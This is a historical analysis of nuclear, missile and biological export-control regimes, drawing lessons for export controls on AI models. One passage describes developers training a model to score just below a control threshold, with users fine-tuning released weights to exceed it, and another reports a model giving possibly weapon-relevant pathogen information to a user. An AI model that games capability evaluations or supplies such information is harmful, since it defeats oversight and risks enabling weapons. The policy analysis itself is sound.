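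The British sorted possible suppliers into three groups. They approached the five countries they believed made suitable inverters, and then six that might. Partly for political reasons, they did not approach the third group, countries such as the Soviet Union, China and India that they thought could make inverters if they wished. Britain mainly wanted to keep Pakistan from moving closer to Moscow, and officials feared the Soviet Union would exploit an approach, even though they acknowledged that it was generally tough on proliferation. Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978.

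Stewart concludes that the group became a working regime only in the 1990s. If he is right, it deserves less credit than Gheorghe gives it for the slower spread of nuclear weapons after 1975. Governments kept applying the published guidelines, and some consulted one another privately, but the group did not meet at all during the tense early 1980s. Mark Hibbs's remark that the superpowers ran the group "without interruption" therefore cannot apply to its meetings, and the group's survival is weak evidence that such cooperation can withstand a crisis between rivals.

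### Iraq and the rules of 1992

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq, an NPT member, had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme. Iraq, like Pakistan, had bought large amounts of dual-use equipment abroad. Carlton Thorne, who chaired the group's work on dual-use goods, later pointed out that exporters had known about this weakness in export controls for years. He thought the war created the political support for a quick agreement.

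The Cold War was also ending, and France had decided to join the NPT, which removed its main objection to full-scope safeguards. Moscow at first wanted a new forum that would include major customers such as India. It then accepted the old group, though it regretted the absence of the newer suppliers.

A working group met four times in nine months to draft the dual-use rules. In Warsaw, on 3 April 1992, the members adopted them along with full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply. Canada had asked for that condition in 1975, but the members agreed to it only after a second shock. They could still supply a plant without full-scope safeguards if the goods were essential to its safe operation, and they could honour agreements made before they adopted the rule.

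In 1994 Russia was supplying India with enriched uranium and a nuclear power plant, although India did not accept full-scope safeguards, and other members worried that Russia was not keeping its commitment to require them. In 2001 Russia sent fuel to the Indian reactors at Tarapur and cited the safety exception. Almost all the other members rejected that explanation, but Russia had already delivered the fuel, and the group did not penalize it.

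### Exceptions for India and Pakistan

China joined in 2004. For members that join late, the condition of full-scope safeguards applies only to agreements made after they join. China had already built one power reactor for Pakistan at Chashma, and it signed a contract for another there only weeks before joining. Pakistan is outside the NPT and keeps its weapons plants closed to inspectors.

The United States sought the next exception. In 2005 President George W. Bush agreed with India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, to reopen civilian nuclear trade, which the United States had largely cut off after the 1974 test. Washington wanted closer ties with India, partly as a counterweight to China. The guidelines barred this trade without full-scope safeguards, so the United States asked the other members to exempt India.

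Any member could have blocked the decision. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out longest, and China also had reservations. On 6 September 2008, after heavy American lobbying and a public statement in which India repeated its promise not to conduct further nuclear tests, the group agreed to let members sell India reactors and fuel for civilian plants under IAEA safeguards. India committed to separating these plants from its military ones and following the group's export guidelines.

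Supporters of the exemption argued that it put more Indian reactors under inspection than would otherwise have been possible, and that India already had the bomb and would keep it. Critics replied that imported uranium would free India's own supply for weapons, and that other countries had given up nuclear weapons to gain access to this trade, while India gained access and kept its weapons. The critics' case seems stronger on principle. Whether the exemption led India to make more weapons is harder to establish, since India does not publish its production of weapons material.

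France and Russia signed nuclear agreements with India within months of the exemption. The United States had worked hardest for it, but more than fifteen years later no American company had built a reactor in India. This suggests that strategy mattered more to the United States than sales.

China then agreed to build two more reactors at Chashma. It did not ask for an exemption, arguing that an agreement with Pakistan that predated China's membership of the group covered the new reactors. American officials disagreed, but the group had no procedure for settling the dispute. China later built two larger reactors near Karachi, and in December 2024 construction began on a fifth reactor at Chashma. All these plants are under IAEA safeguards, and Pakistan makes its weapons material elsewhere. China therefore undermined the requirement for full-scope safeguards without directly supplying the bomb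 programme. It is unclear how far the Indian exemption prompted these sales, since China had been building reactors for Pakistan since the early 1990s.

India applied for full membership in 2016, with American support, and Pakistan applied soon afterwards. China opposed admitting India on its own and insisted that the group first agree on rules for all applicants outside the NPT. Since admitting new members also requires consensus, neither country has joined. If India joined, it could block Pakistan.

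*A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2017) contrasts these disputes with the group's first twenty years, when members avoided geostrategic confrontation. The contrast is real, but it makes the early group look slightly better than it was. The group did not meet for fourteen of those years, and the British kept the inverter problem from Moscow for strategic reasons.

The group's members, which still include the United States, Russia and China, agree more easily about technical lists than about India. In July 2022, five months after Russia invaded Ukraine, they sent the IAEA a letter about their dual-use guidelines. The IAEA circulated a new revision that October as *Comunicación recibida de la Misión Permanente de la República Argentina* (2022).

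### Why the sellers held back

Under the guidelines, a seller that insisted on safeguards was less likely to lose sales, since its rivals were supposed to insist on them too. In 1975, French officials said they wanted common rules so that suppliers would not use lax conditions to win business. The 2019 letter accompanying Part 2 likewise refers to the need to keep assurances about proliferation separate from commercial competition. The suppliers could still compete on price, financing and reactor quality.

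The sellers also gave up only a small part of their trade at first. They agreed to be cautious about selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, and existing contracts were exempt. They accepted stricter rules only after India's and then Iraq's nuclear programs had shown how badly the old rules worked. Both programs had used goods that members' own companies sold, so it was difficult to blame outsiders.

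Strategic interests, however, favored supplying India and Pakistan. The United States wanted India as a partner, China wanted to support Pakistan, and Russia had old ties with India. Both recipients already had a nuclear weapons capability, so a supplier could tell itself that another civilian reactor would do little additional harm, while the political gain was large. In the earlier calculation, *d* had fallen and *g* had risen.

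Requiring consensus did little to stop members from interpreting the group's rules loosely. The United States needed every member's agreement to exempt India openly and had to obtain some Indian promises along the way, whereas China could interpret its old contract with Pakistan broadly without anyone's agreement. A government that wants to help a partner may find it easier to stretch the rules than to ask for an exception.

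The exceptions have been for reactors and fuel. No member is publicly known to have sold India or Pakistan an enrichment or reprocessing plant since 1992, and the group's 2011 criteria rule out such a sale because neither country belongs to the NPT. The suppliers have been strictest about the plants that lead most directly to a bomb, even with friendly buyers.

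## The Missile Technology Control Regime: a numerical threshold and a rival outside the club

The Soviet Union helped write the rules on nuclear exports but had no part in the first rules on missiles. In 1978 and 1979, during talks with Moscow on arms sales, American officials raised the idea of global restrictions on ballistic missiles, but nothing came of it. In November 1982 President Reagan made it American policy to hinder the spread of missiles able to carry nuclear weapons, and his officials opened talks with the other members of the Group of Seven. The seven governments settled the main terms by 1985 and announced the MTCR on 16 April 1987. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says the regime's main strategic purpose was to keep missiles like the Soviet Scud from Moscow's client states.

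The regime therefore began as a measure against one rival's customers. Russia and China came to it later, apparently more because of American sanctions and offers of business than because of a shared fear of missiles.

### Where the numbers came from

A rocket that launches satellites can also carry a warhead, so the founders went by a rocket's performance rather than its stated purpose. Richard Speier, a Defense Department official who took part, later recorded how they arrived at the figures, and CSIS reprints his account.

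A Defense Department working group met on 3 June 1983 to decide what counted as a nuclear-capable missile. A specialist at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory estimated that the lightest nuclear warhead a new nuclear state was likely to build would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kg, and the group settled on 500 kg. It based the range on Korea, the most compact region to which such missiles might spread, where an army would need about 300 km to keep its launchers well behind the front and still reach targets far beyond it. The group also proposed an accuracy of 10 km, because a less accurate missile would do much less damage to a city. The current test for complete missiles does not include accuracy.

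The regime's rules consist of short guidelines and a long technical annex, which sorts goods into two categories.

| | Category I | Category II |
|---|---|---|
| Complete systems | Rockets and drones able to carry at least 500 kg at least 300 km | Other rockets and drones with a range of at least 300 km, whatever they carry |
| Parts and technology | Major subsystems such as rocket stages, and the plants that make them | Engines, propellants, navigation equipment, special materials and test equipment |
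| Rule | A strong presumption to deny, whatever the purpose; no exports of production plants | Case-by-case review |

The MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer* still allow a government to export a Category I item on "rare occasions". The exporting government must first obtain binding promises from the buyer's government, and it takes responsibility for ensuring that the buyer uses the item only as stated. Governments must also weigh the risk that terrorists will obtain an item.

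Members never vote on a sale, but changes to the common rules need consensus (MTCR handbook, 2017). Their rule against competition is stricter than the one in the nuclear group's published guidelines. According to CSIS, if one member refuses to export an item, the others agree to refuse it too.

The 500 kg figure suited an early nuclear warhead, but it made less sense after the members extended the regime to chemical and biological weapons in the early 1990s, since a much lighter load of those can do great harm. The members responded partly by adding a test of intent. The strong presumption to deny now applies to any missile, on the list or not, if the exporting government judges that the buyer means to use it to deliver such weapons.

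### A lighter warhead and a longer range

In the early 1990s China was selling Pakistan technology for the M-11, a solid-fuel missile. Analysts usually estimated that it could carry a payload of about 800 kg roughly 280 km, which appeared to put it just short of Category I. But a missile can fly farther with a lighter payload, and governments applying the annex are supposed to take this trade-off into account.

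A rough calculation shows how much it matters. A rocket's final speed depends on the logarithm of its mass with full tanks divided by its mass when the fuel runs out. Over a few hundred kilometres, its range grows roughly with the square of that speed. Suppose a missile has 2,400 kg of propellant and 600 kg of structure and engine, and carries 800 kg for 280 km. The other ranges in the table follow from the formula, which ignores air resistance and the curve of the Earth.

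| Warhead (kg) | Mass at launch (kg) | Mass after the fuel runs out (kg) | Ratio | Approximate range (km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,600 | 2.50 | 235 |
| 800 | 3,800 | 1,400 | 2.71 | 280 |
| 700 | 3,700 | 1,300 | 2.85 | 305 |
| 500 | 3,500 | 1,100 | 3.18 | 375 |

The brochure for this missile would list a range of 280 km, but the missile can carry 500 kg about 375 km, so it belongs in Category I. The buyer can get the longer range by fitting a smaller warhead, without a new engine or more fuel.

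The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) closes several similar gaps. It defines range as the greatest distance the design allows with full tanks, regardless of operating restrictions. For a drone, this is the distance of a one-way flight, so a seller cannot halve the figure by assuming a return flight.

Sellers responded by designing missiles that actually stay below the line. Russia offers an export version of its Iskander missile with a stated range of 280 km and a payload of 480 kg. India and Russia gave their jointly built BrahMos cruise missile a range of about 290 km, then began testing a longer-range version after India joined the regime in 2016. The threshold still restrains sellers somewhat, because the buyer gets a weaker missile than it might have had. But a 480 kg warhead is almost as dangerous as a 500 kg one, even though the first faces case-by-case review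 and the second near-certain refusal.

Developers could respond the same way to any threshold for AI models, including the one in China's draft export controls, by training a model to score just below the limit. A user who downloads the weights could then make the model more capable by fine-tuning it, much as the missile's buyer extends its range with a lighter warhead. The missile annex suggests a partial solution, which is to measure what the item could do after modest changes by the recipient. This takes a few lines of arithmetic for a missile, but nobody has a comparable formula for an AI model.

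### How drones strained the threshold

The founders counted drones as missiles, since a pilotless aircraft could carry a warhead on a one-way flight. Later drones, such as the American MQ-9 Reaper, are reusable aircraft that circle for hours, drop bombs and return. The Reaper still meets the Category I test, so the strong presumption of denial applied to its export as it would to a ballistic missile's. Crewed fighters, which carry far more, fall outside the regime.

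The United States began asking the other members to relax the rule in 2017. *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing, describes a March 2018 proposal to move some slower drones to Category II, which American officials revised repeatedly to meet other members' concerns. The members did not reach a consensus, so in July 2020 the Trump administration announced unilaterally that it would treat selected drones with a top speed below 800 km/h as Category II. President Biden kept that policy, and in January 2025 he gave officials more freedom to approve Category I exports to trusted partners, though not exports of complete production plants.

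On 15 September 2025 the second Trump administration went further. The State Department said it would review requests for drones much as it reviews requests for fighter aircraft, so these requests no longer face a presumption of denial. The motive was largely commercial. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu 2025) reports that an American official told Reuters the United States aimed to lead the drone market and stop losing it to Turkish and Chinese sellers. Exporters of any controlled item argue that foreign sellers will supply it anyway, and here the government that had founded the regime accepted that argument.

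Reuters (2025) reported that the change would unlock a Saudi request for more than 100 MQ-9s. It is harder to tell how many sales the new policy has caused. Washington had already made exceptions to the old presumption for favoured buyers. Before the change, it approved a possible sale of eight MQ-9Bs to Qatar, worth $1.96 billion, according to Shephard's *US approves possible $1.96 billion MQ-9B drone sale for Qatar*. The United States and Iran together account for 86 percent of military drone exports, according to SIPRI data summarised in *Most U.S. drone shipments went to Ukraine while Iran’s went to Russia* (Udinmwen, 2026). But most of the American shipments went to Ukraine, and in September 2025 Washington was still withholding large drones from Kyiv for fear that Russia would capture their technology, so the figures are weak evidence about sales of Reaper-class drones.

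The US Commerce Department, which licenses civilian and dual-use goods, has loosened its rules on smaller drones twice in 2026. Its rule of 13 August lets firms export many drones that fly for less than three hours and less than 300 km to most countries without a licence, partly because buyers can already get similar models elsewhere. Mondaq's *Critical Updates To Certain U.S. Export Controls For UAVs* notes that drones able to carry 500 kg for 300 km remain under the department's missile controls. Commerce therefore still applies this threshold, while the State Department has largely stopped applying it to military drones.

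CSIS argues that the old policy was self-defeating because American refusals encouraged Turkey, South Korea and Israel to build their own drones and opened the market to China, which attaches fewer conditions to its sales. Ukraine was flying Turkish Bayraktars when Russia invaded in February 2022, but that model carries only about 150 kg and would not fall under Category I. The later American worry about capture also suggests that the regime was not the only obstacle to supplying Ukraine. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that an exception for drones could justify a later one for conventionally armed missiles. CSIS now wants a presumption in favour of missile sales to close allies, which in effect bears him out.

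### Russia: satellite launches in return for restraint

In January 1991 Glavkosmos, the trading arm of the Soviet space programme, agreed to sell India rocket engines that burn liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, and the technology to make them. India wanted the engines for the upper stage of a satellite launcher. The United States objected that rocket stages and their production technology belonged to Category I whatever their purpose. India and Russia answered that such an engine was poorly suited to a weapon because crews would have to load extremely cold fuel shortly before launch. Their engineering argument was good, but the guidelines made no exception for it.

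In May 1992 Washington imposed two years of sanctions on Glavkosmos and the Indian space agency, and then threatened to widen them. In July 1993 Russia agreed to withhold the production technology and to follow the regime's guidelines. In return, the United States let Russia launch up to eight commercial satellites into high orbit for foreign customers by the end of 2000, under an agreement that Vice-President Al Gore and the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, signed in September. The United States could grant or refuse this business because most commercial satellites contained American parts and needed an American licence. The two governments also agreed to build a space station together.

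India received seven finished engines without the know-how to build them and did not successfully fly an engine of its own until January 2014. Russia joined the regime in 1995.

In the earlier calculation of a supplier's choice, Russia had little harm *d* to fear from an Indian satellite launcher. Washington made refusing the sale worthwhile by changing the gain *g*. Sanctions reduced what Russia could earn from it, and launches for Western customers were worth more to a space industry that badly needed foreign currency. In the nuclear bargain of 1975, by contrast, Moscow already wanted much the same controls as Washington. The later deal with Russia worked because Washington could offer something valuable and could withdraw it.

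After Russia joined, Russian organisations kept helping Iran's missile programme, and the United States sanctioned several of them in 1998 and 1999. An analysis from the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, quotes the complaint that Russia was "an active proliferator". Moscow had accepted the rules, but in the disorder of the 1990s it could not or would not impose them on all of its institutes.

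### China: sanctions, waivers and promises

China had stronger reasons to sell. Pakistan was its partner against India, so Beijing partly benefited from a better Pakistani missile force. The United States had to bargain with China for restraint several times.

| Year | American action | Chinese promise |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–92 | Sanctions over M-11 components for Pakistan, then their removal | To follow the regime's guidelines |
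| 1993–94 | Sanctions again over the same missile, then their removal | Not to export missiles "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kg for 300 km |
| 2000 | A waiver of further sanctions, and new licences for satellite launches | Not to help any country develop nuclear-capable ballistic missiles, and to publish export rules |
| 2002 | | Publication of the rules and a control list |
| 2004 | Sanctions on Chinese firms continue | Application for membership, unsuccessful |

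The 1994 wording accounted for the trade-off between warhead weight and range (Carnegie Endowment 2001, chronology). China could no longer rely on the M-11's specified range of 280 km, because the test was how far the missile could carry 500 kg.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, the United States determined in 1991 and 1993 that China had sent Pakistan Category II missile components. American intelligence agencies came to believe that China had sent whole missiles too, but the government never made a formal finding. Such a finding would have triggered much heavier sanctions, which would also have hurt American firms. Each round of sanctions threatened the business of American satellite makers, who wanted cheap launches on Chinese rockets.

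China made its next pledge on 21 November 2000, defining nuclear-capable missiles by the same 500 kg payload and 300 km range. Scoblic (2000) reported in *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions* that, in return, the Clinton administration resumed licensing American satellites for launch on Chinese rockets and dropped sanctions over past transfers to Pakistan and Iran, though it still punished the Pakistani and Iranian organisations that had received the goods. The two countries also agreed to discuss extending China's access to the commercial launch market, so the offer resembled the one that had worked with Russia.

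Less than a year later, in September 2001, the United States sanctioned a Chinese company for sending missile technology to Pakistan and stopped satellite exports for two years. China did not publish its missile export rules until August 2002. They were modelled on the regime's and required exporters to get a government licence for listed goods. Congressional Research Service (2006) counts 15 occasions on which the Bush administration had sanctioned Chinese entities over missiles or chemical weapons. The sanctions fell on companies, including large state-owned ones, and not on the government, so the record does not show whether Beijing was unable to control its exporters or did not try very hard.

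In *Reluctant Restraint* (2007), a history of China's nonproliferation policy, Evan Medeiros attributes China's commitments in large part to American pressure. He finds that missiles were the hardest area. Chinese leaders did not see missiles as a special kind of weapon, and they linked their own sales to American arms sales to Taiwan. President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan in September 1992, months after China's first promise. From Beijing's point of view, the regime restricted the weapon China was good at making but not the aircraft the United States was selling to Taiwan.

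When the members turned down China's application in 2004, the United States was still imposing sanctions over Chinese exports. The Arms Control Association reports that a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Kong Quan, called the sanctions "wrong practices" that would not help cooperation between the two countries. Ten other countries also failed to get in that year, including Romania and Slovenia, which had just joined NATO.

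### China's case against supplier clubs

More broadly, Beijing objects that a small number of advanced countries write the rules for a trade everyone depends on. In its view, export control groups discriminate because their members trade freely with one another while poorer countries lose access to technology with peaceful uses. China also argues that powerful members make exceptions for friendly countries and use export controls to hold back competitors.

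In December 2021 it took this argument to the UN General Assembly with a resolution on international cooperation on peaceful uses. The resolution called on governments to remove restrictions on peaceful trade that were incompatible with their treaty obligations, and asked the UN secretary-general to collect their views. It passed 78 to 53, though the United States and most of its allies voted against it. Russia, a member of both the missile regime and the nuclear group, supported it.

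The opponents replied that export controls make trade easier, since a supplier that trusts a buyer's safeguards is more willing to sell. They also objected that the resolution treated peaceful cooperation and nonproliferation as opposed, although existing treaties already dealt with both. The missile guidelines partly support their position, since they welcome adherence by any state and disclaim any intention to impede national space programmes, provided that the programmes could not contribute to delivery systems for weapons of mass destruction. But India's engine deal was part of a space programme, and that condition was broad enough to stop it.

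China's criticism has had some force since 2020, when the United States reinterpreted the rule on drones after failing to persuade the other members to change it. But China weakened its case when it applied to join the missile regime, and it uses the consensus rule in the nuclear group to keep India out. China seems to object less to supplier clubs in general than to clubs whose rules its rivals set without it.

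### What the regime stopped

The cancellation of Argentina's Condor II missile is the regime's best-known success. Argentina worked on the missile in the 1980s with money from Egypt and Iraq and help from West German and other European engineers. It was designed to carry about 500 kg some 1,000 km. The new regime gave Washington a common standard to cite when pressing its allies, and European help dwindled. President Carlos Menem's government cancelled the project in the early 1990s and later handed over the parts to be destroyed. Export controls contributed, but Argentina was also short of money, its elected government wanted to rein in the armed forces, and Menem wanted good relations with the United States.

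CSIS adds Iraq, South Africa and Brazil to the list of programmes that the controls slowed or helped to end. Iraq is a weak example because a lost war and UN inspectors were mainly responsible for curbing its programme. South Africa and Brazil are better examples. The *MTCR Handbook* lists both, along with Argentina, among the later members, and membership gave all three easier access to the technology that the regime had denied them.

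The regime did much less to stop countries that had a supplier outside it. North Korea obtained Soviet-made Scuds from Egypt around 1980, copied them and sold the copies to Iran and others. It then developed the longer-range Nodong, the basis for Pakistan's Ghauri and Iran's Shahab-3. So Pakistan could buy from North Korea even as American pressure limited what China would sell.

The members also tried negotiation and interception to stop North Korea's missile exports. In talks in 2000, North Korea asked for $1 billion a year to stop exporting missiles, and the two sides never agreed on a price. In December 2002, Spanish and American forces boarded a ship carrying 15 North Korean Scuds to Yemen, but let it go because they had no right under international law to seize the cargo.

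The Acronym Institute concluded that supply controls could work only while the members alone held the key technology, and that this had long ceased to be true. Dinshaw Mistry's *Containing Missile Proliferation* (2003) is somewhat more favourable. It finds that the regime, together with American diplomacy, restrained countries such as Argentina, Brazil and South Africa but not the more determined programmes in North Korea, Iran, Pakistan and India. Mistry's account fits the cases better, since delaying a programme can be worthwhile when a new government may cancel it.

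Demand for missiles also eventually weakened some of the restraint among allies. In 1979 the United States limited South Korea's missiles to a range of 180 km with a 500 kg warhead. It raised the range limit to 300 km in 1997 and 800 km in 2012, and dropped it in 2021. Russia, a member of the regime, has received missiles and drones from North Korea and Iran, two of the countries the regime was meant to contain.

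### Adherence without membership

China remains an adherent, meaning that it promises to follow the rules without being a member. NTI lists Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia as adherents that the members formally recognise, and says Israel, Romania and others follow the guidelines less formally.

The arrangement has advantages for Beijing. No rival can veto an adherent's promise, and the adherent writes the rules into its own law in its own words. China could present its 2002 regulations as a national decision without accepting the authority of a club it considers discriminatory. Washington got a published list and a shared numerical threshold to cite when it complained about a sale.

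But a country that adheres to the guidelines without joining has no vote on changes and no seat at the meetings where members share information about suspicious buyers. Its promise also need not cover what the members later add. China's 2000 pledge concerned ballistic missiles, and press and expert reports now name China as an exporter of Category I drones, according to the Congressional Research Service. No body exists to decide whether such sales break China's 1992 promise to follow the guidelines as a whole, and the United States has made it harder to object to them by reinterpreting the guidelines itself.

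An adherence arrangement for open weights would let each government put the same threshold into its own export law without a treaty or an admission vote. Each could check the other's published models directly, whereas the two spent years disputing what China had shipped to Pakistan. They would still need to agree on how to measure a model and what happens when one changes its measurements. The missile bargain also depended on satellite launches that the United States could license or refuse. China's promises from 1992 to 2000 each came with relief from American sanctions, and the promises alone did not reliably stop the missile sales.

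## The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban on transfer without inspection

The Biological Weapons Convention is stricter than the missile regime, whose members may build any missile they like for their own forces. Parties to the convention gave up a whole class of weapons and promised not to help anyone else get them, but they set up no inspections. The Soviet Union, which had helped write the treaty, broke the ban on possession almost at once. There is much less evidence that it broke the ban on transfer.

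### Cheap weapons and strong countries

By 1969 the United States had been making biological weapons for about 25 years. That May President Nixon ordered a review of chemical and biological weapons, and on 25 November he announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, would destroy its stocks and would limit its research to defence. In February 1970 he extended this policy to toxins, which are poisons that living things produce.

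The officials who carried out the review saw no compelling military advantage in germ weapons. Germs take days to disable an enemy, may blow the wrong way, and can infect the attacker's own side. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option, but the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter a germ attack. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em."

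*A Farewell to Germs* (Tucker, 2002) examines how the Nixon administration decided to renounce biological weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Henry Kissinger and advised the administration, argued that cheap weapons of mass destruction would add little to the strength of a country that already had nuclear weapons, but would let dozens of weak countries kill on a similar scale. He concluded that the United States would be better off if nobody had them.

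*Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, gives a more cynical version of this argument. American planners feared that poorer countries would acquire a "poor man's atomic bomb", so Nixon implied that germ weapons had little military use, although secret trials had shown that they could kill on a huge scale. The review also mentions the heavy criticism of American use of toxic herbicides in the Vietnam War, some of which the United States could answer relatively painlessly by giving up germ weapons.

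### Separating germs from gas

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons but not their possession, and diplomats had usually treated the two together. In 1968 Britain had already suggested dealing with biological weapons first, and in July 1969 it presented a draft convention. The British reasoned that armies had used gas on a large scale, and that those with remaining stocks would not give them up without inspection. Few armies had any experience with biological weapons, so governments might accept a ban on them even though nobody could verify it. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group likewise urged policymakers to keep the differences between the two in mind in *US Policies on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), a report for Nixon's review.

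The Soviet Union objected that a separate treaty on biological weapons would weaken the 1925 protocol and make gas seem acceptable. The objection also embarrassed Washington, which was using tear gas in Vietnam. On 30 March 1971 Moscow and its allies reversed their position and presented a draft treaty that covered only germs and toxins. Their reasons remain unclear, but a treaty without inspectors would hold the Americans to a promise they had already made and would barely constrain Moscow if it chose to cheat.

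On 5 August 1971 the two superpowers presented separate drafts with identical wording, as they had done for the NPT in 1967, which let each describe the text as its own. Both left out the British draft's ban on use and its procedure for the UN secretary-general to investigate alleged use. To answer the complaint about gas, the final treaty committed its parties to continue negotiating on chemical weapons. Those talks lasted until 1992 and produced a convention that, unlike the BWC, has inspectors.

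### What the treaty requires

Article I bans germs whose type or quantity has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", without listing specific ones. (Prophylactic means preventing disease.) A laboratory may therefore keep anthrax to test a vaccine, but the same anthrax is illegal if the government means to use it in a weapon. This wording has kept the treaty current because it covers germs that nobody could have made in 1972. But an inspector who found the anthrax would learn little about its purpose.

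In September 2001 The New York Times reported that the CIA had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet and tested it, without live germs, to see how well it worked. Officials called this defensive research, but some arms control experts thought it illegal because Article I also bans weapons designed to spread germs for hostile purposes and makes no explicit exception for studying them.

AI companies have a similar problem judging their users' intent. NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* notes that using a biological tool reveals almost nothing about intent. Anthropic looked at which pathogens a user was working on and at signs such as the user's institution and any attempt to hide their identity. Its model still gave information to one user whose research could have contributed to a weapon, because the stated aim was to weaken a pathogen.

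Article II required parties to destroy their stocks or convert them to peaceful use within nine months. A later review conference called for complete and effective destruction (text published by the Acronym Institute), but no one was responsible for confirming that it happened.

Article III, as reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes*, forbids parties to transfer the banned items to "any recipient whatsoever, directly or indirectly". It also forbids them to help any state, group of states or international organisation to make or acquire such items. This second rule does not mention private persons, but the parties have since agreed that the article covers recipients at every level, including groups inside a country. Article III has no exception for trusted customers, whereas the nuclear and missile guidelines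 sometimes let a government approve a sale to one.

Article IV requires each party to prohibit and prevent the same acts on its own territory, but lets each government decide what laws it needs to do so. Britain passed a law in 1974. The United States did not make it a specific crime for private persons to develop germ weapons until 1990, fifteen years after it ratified the treaty. Resolution 1540 later imposed a similar duty on all UN members.

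Parties that suspect a breach can consult one another under Article V or complain to the Security Council under Article VI. The Council may then investigate, unless a permanent member vetoes it. No party made an Article VI complaint until 2022, when Russia accused the United States of supporting military biological work in Ukraine. Russia first called a consultative meeting, which did not settle the matter. On 2 November the Council rejected Russia's request for an investigation. Only Russia and China voted in favour, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and ten members abstained.

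Article X sets out the right to peaceful exchange and obliges parties to avoid hampering one another's economic and technological development. If a government cites Article III to refuse the sale of a fermenter, a tank for growing microbes, the buyer can cite Article X to object.

### The Australia Group's lists

For more than its first decade, the treaty gave exporters no list of goods to watch, and Iraq benefited. In the 1980s the American Type Culture Collection, a non-profit supplier of microbes to laboratories, sent anthrax and botulinum strains to the University of Baghdad with the US government's approval. European companies sold Iraq nearly 40 tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria. Iraq, which had signed the treaty but not ratified it, used both the strains and the nutrients in its weapons programme. The exporters apparently thought they were supplying hospitals and researchers.

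Australia had begun to coordinate export controls in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran. Fifteen governments attended the first meeting, and the Australia Group now has 42 member countries and the European Union. It concentrated on chemicals until the early 1990s, when it agreed on lists of germs, toxins and equipment. As in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, each member issues its own export licences and notifies the others when it refuses one. A member should also consult before approving a sale essentially identical to one that another member has refused in the previous three years.

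The equipment list includes freeze-dryers and sealed fermenters that hold 20 litres or more. The threshold for fermenters was 100 litres until 2002, when members lowered it as part of changes aimed partly at terrorism. Any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary, because legitimate laboratories and food companies also use this equipment. Lewis (2026) recalls in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* that officials once considered restricting breweries.

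Russia and China do not belong to the group. China put a similar list into its export law in October 2002, two months after its missile rules. In both cases it accepted much of the relevant group's rules without joining. Several developing countries argue that the group's controls violate Article X. Its members reply that they refuse very few sales, and that Article III obliges them to refuse any sale that would help a weapons programme.

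### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was expanding its work on germ weapons while other governments were still ratifying the treaty. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist and vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, had persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering could produce much better weapons. In 1973 and 1974 the government set up Biopreparat, officially a maker of civilian medicines. Its institutes and the armed forces' own laboratories eventually employed tens of thousands of people. According to Ken Alibek, a former deputy director who emigrated to the United States, they developed antibiotic-resistant strains and prepared smallpox for use in missiles. Soviet scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

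On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In March 1980, during the convention's first review conference, the United States asked Moscow for an explanation, but it never took the matter to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto.

Meselson found the Soviet explanation plausible for years. But in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party's leader in Sverdlovsk at the time of the outbreak, acknowledged that the military had caused it. Meselson and his colleagues went to the city, mapped where the victims had been and compared the map with weather records. They reported in *Science* in 1994 that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the plant. The cause had stayed in question for thirteen years, although a visit by outside scientists in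 1979 might have established it.

Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. The British and American governments raised his account with Mikhail Gorbachev in private, partly to avoid damaging other negotiations with him. In 1992 Russia promised to end the programme and agreed to mutual visits with the United States and Britain. American and British experts saw several civilian sites, but Russia never let them into its military laboratories, and the visits stopped within a few years.

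### The inspection protocol of 2001

In 1995 the parties began to negotiate a protocol that would have created an inspectorate. Governments would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories and accepted routine visits to them. A party could also have requested an investigation of a suspicious site. By 2001 the chairman had produced a compromise text, though governments still disagreed about export controls and the scope of the visits. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the text, saying that it would not catch cheats and would expose military and commercial secrets.

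His doubt about catching cheats was reasonable. The New York Times report on the CIA's bomblet also described Project Bacchus, in which the Pentagon built a small germ plant in the Nevada desert from parts that anyone could buy. The plant grew harmless relatives of anthrax to test whether such a facility could be detected. Lewis also cites the American bombing of a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan in 1998, which relied on satellite pictures and a soil sample. The suspicion at the time concerned an ingredient of nerve gas, not germ weapons as he describes, but the case still shows how badly a government can misjudge a factory from outside.

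Inspectors could still have been useful without catching everything. They could have questioned staff, compared records with the equipment on site and made a large programme like Biopreparat harder to hide. But the protocol would probably have done little about a plant as small as Bacchus.

### Where the talks stand

The parties returned to verification in 2022, when their ninth review conference set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group decides everything by consensus and must report to the tenth conference in 2027. It was meant to finish in December 2025, but *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (CBW Events, 2025) records that it could not agree on a final report.

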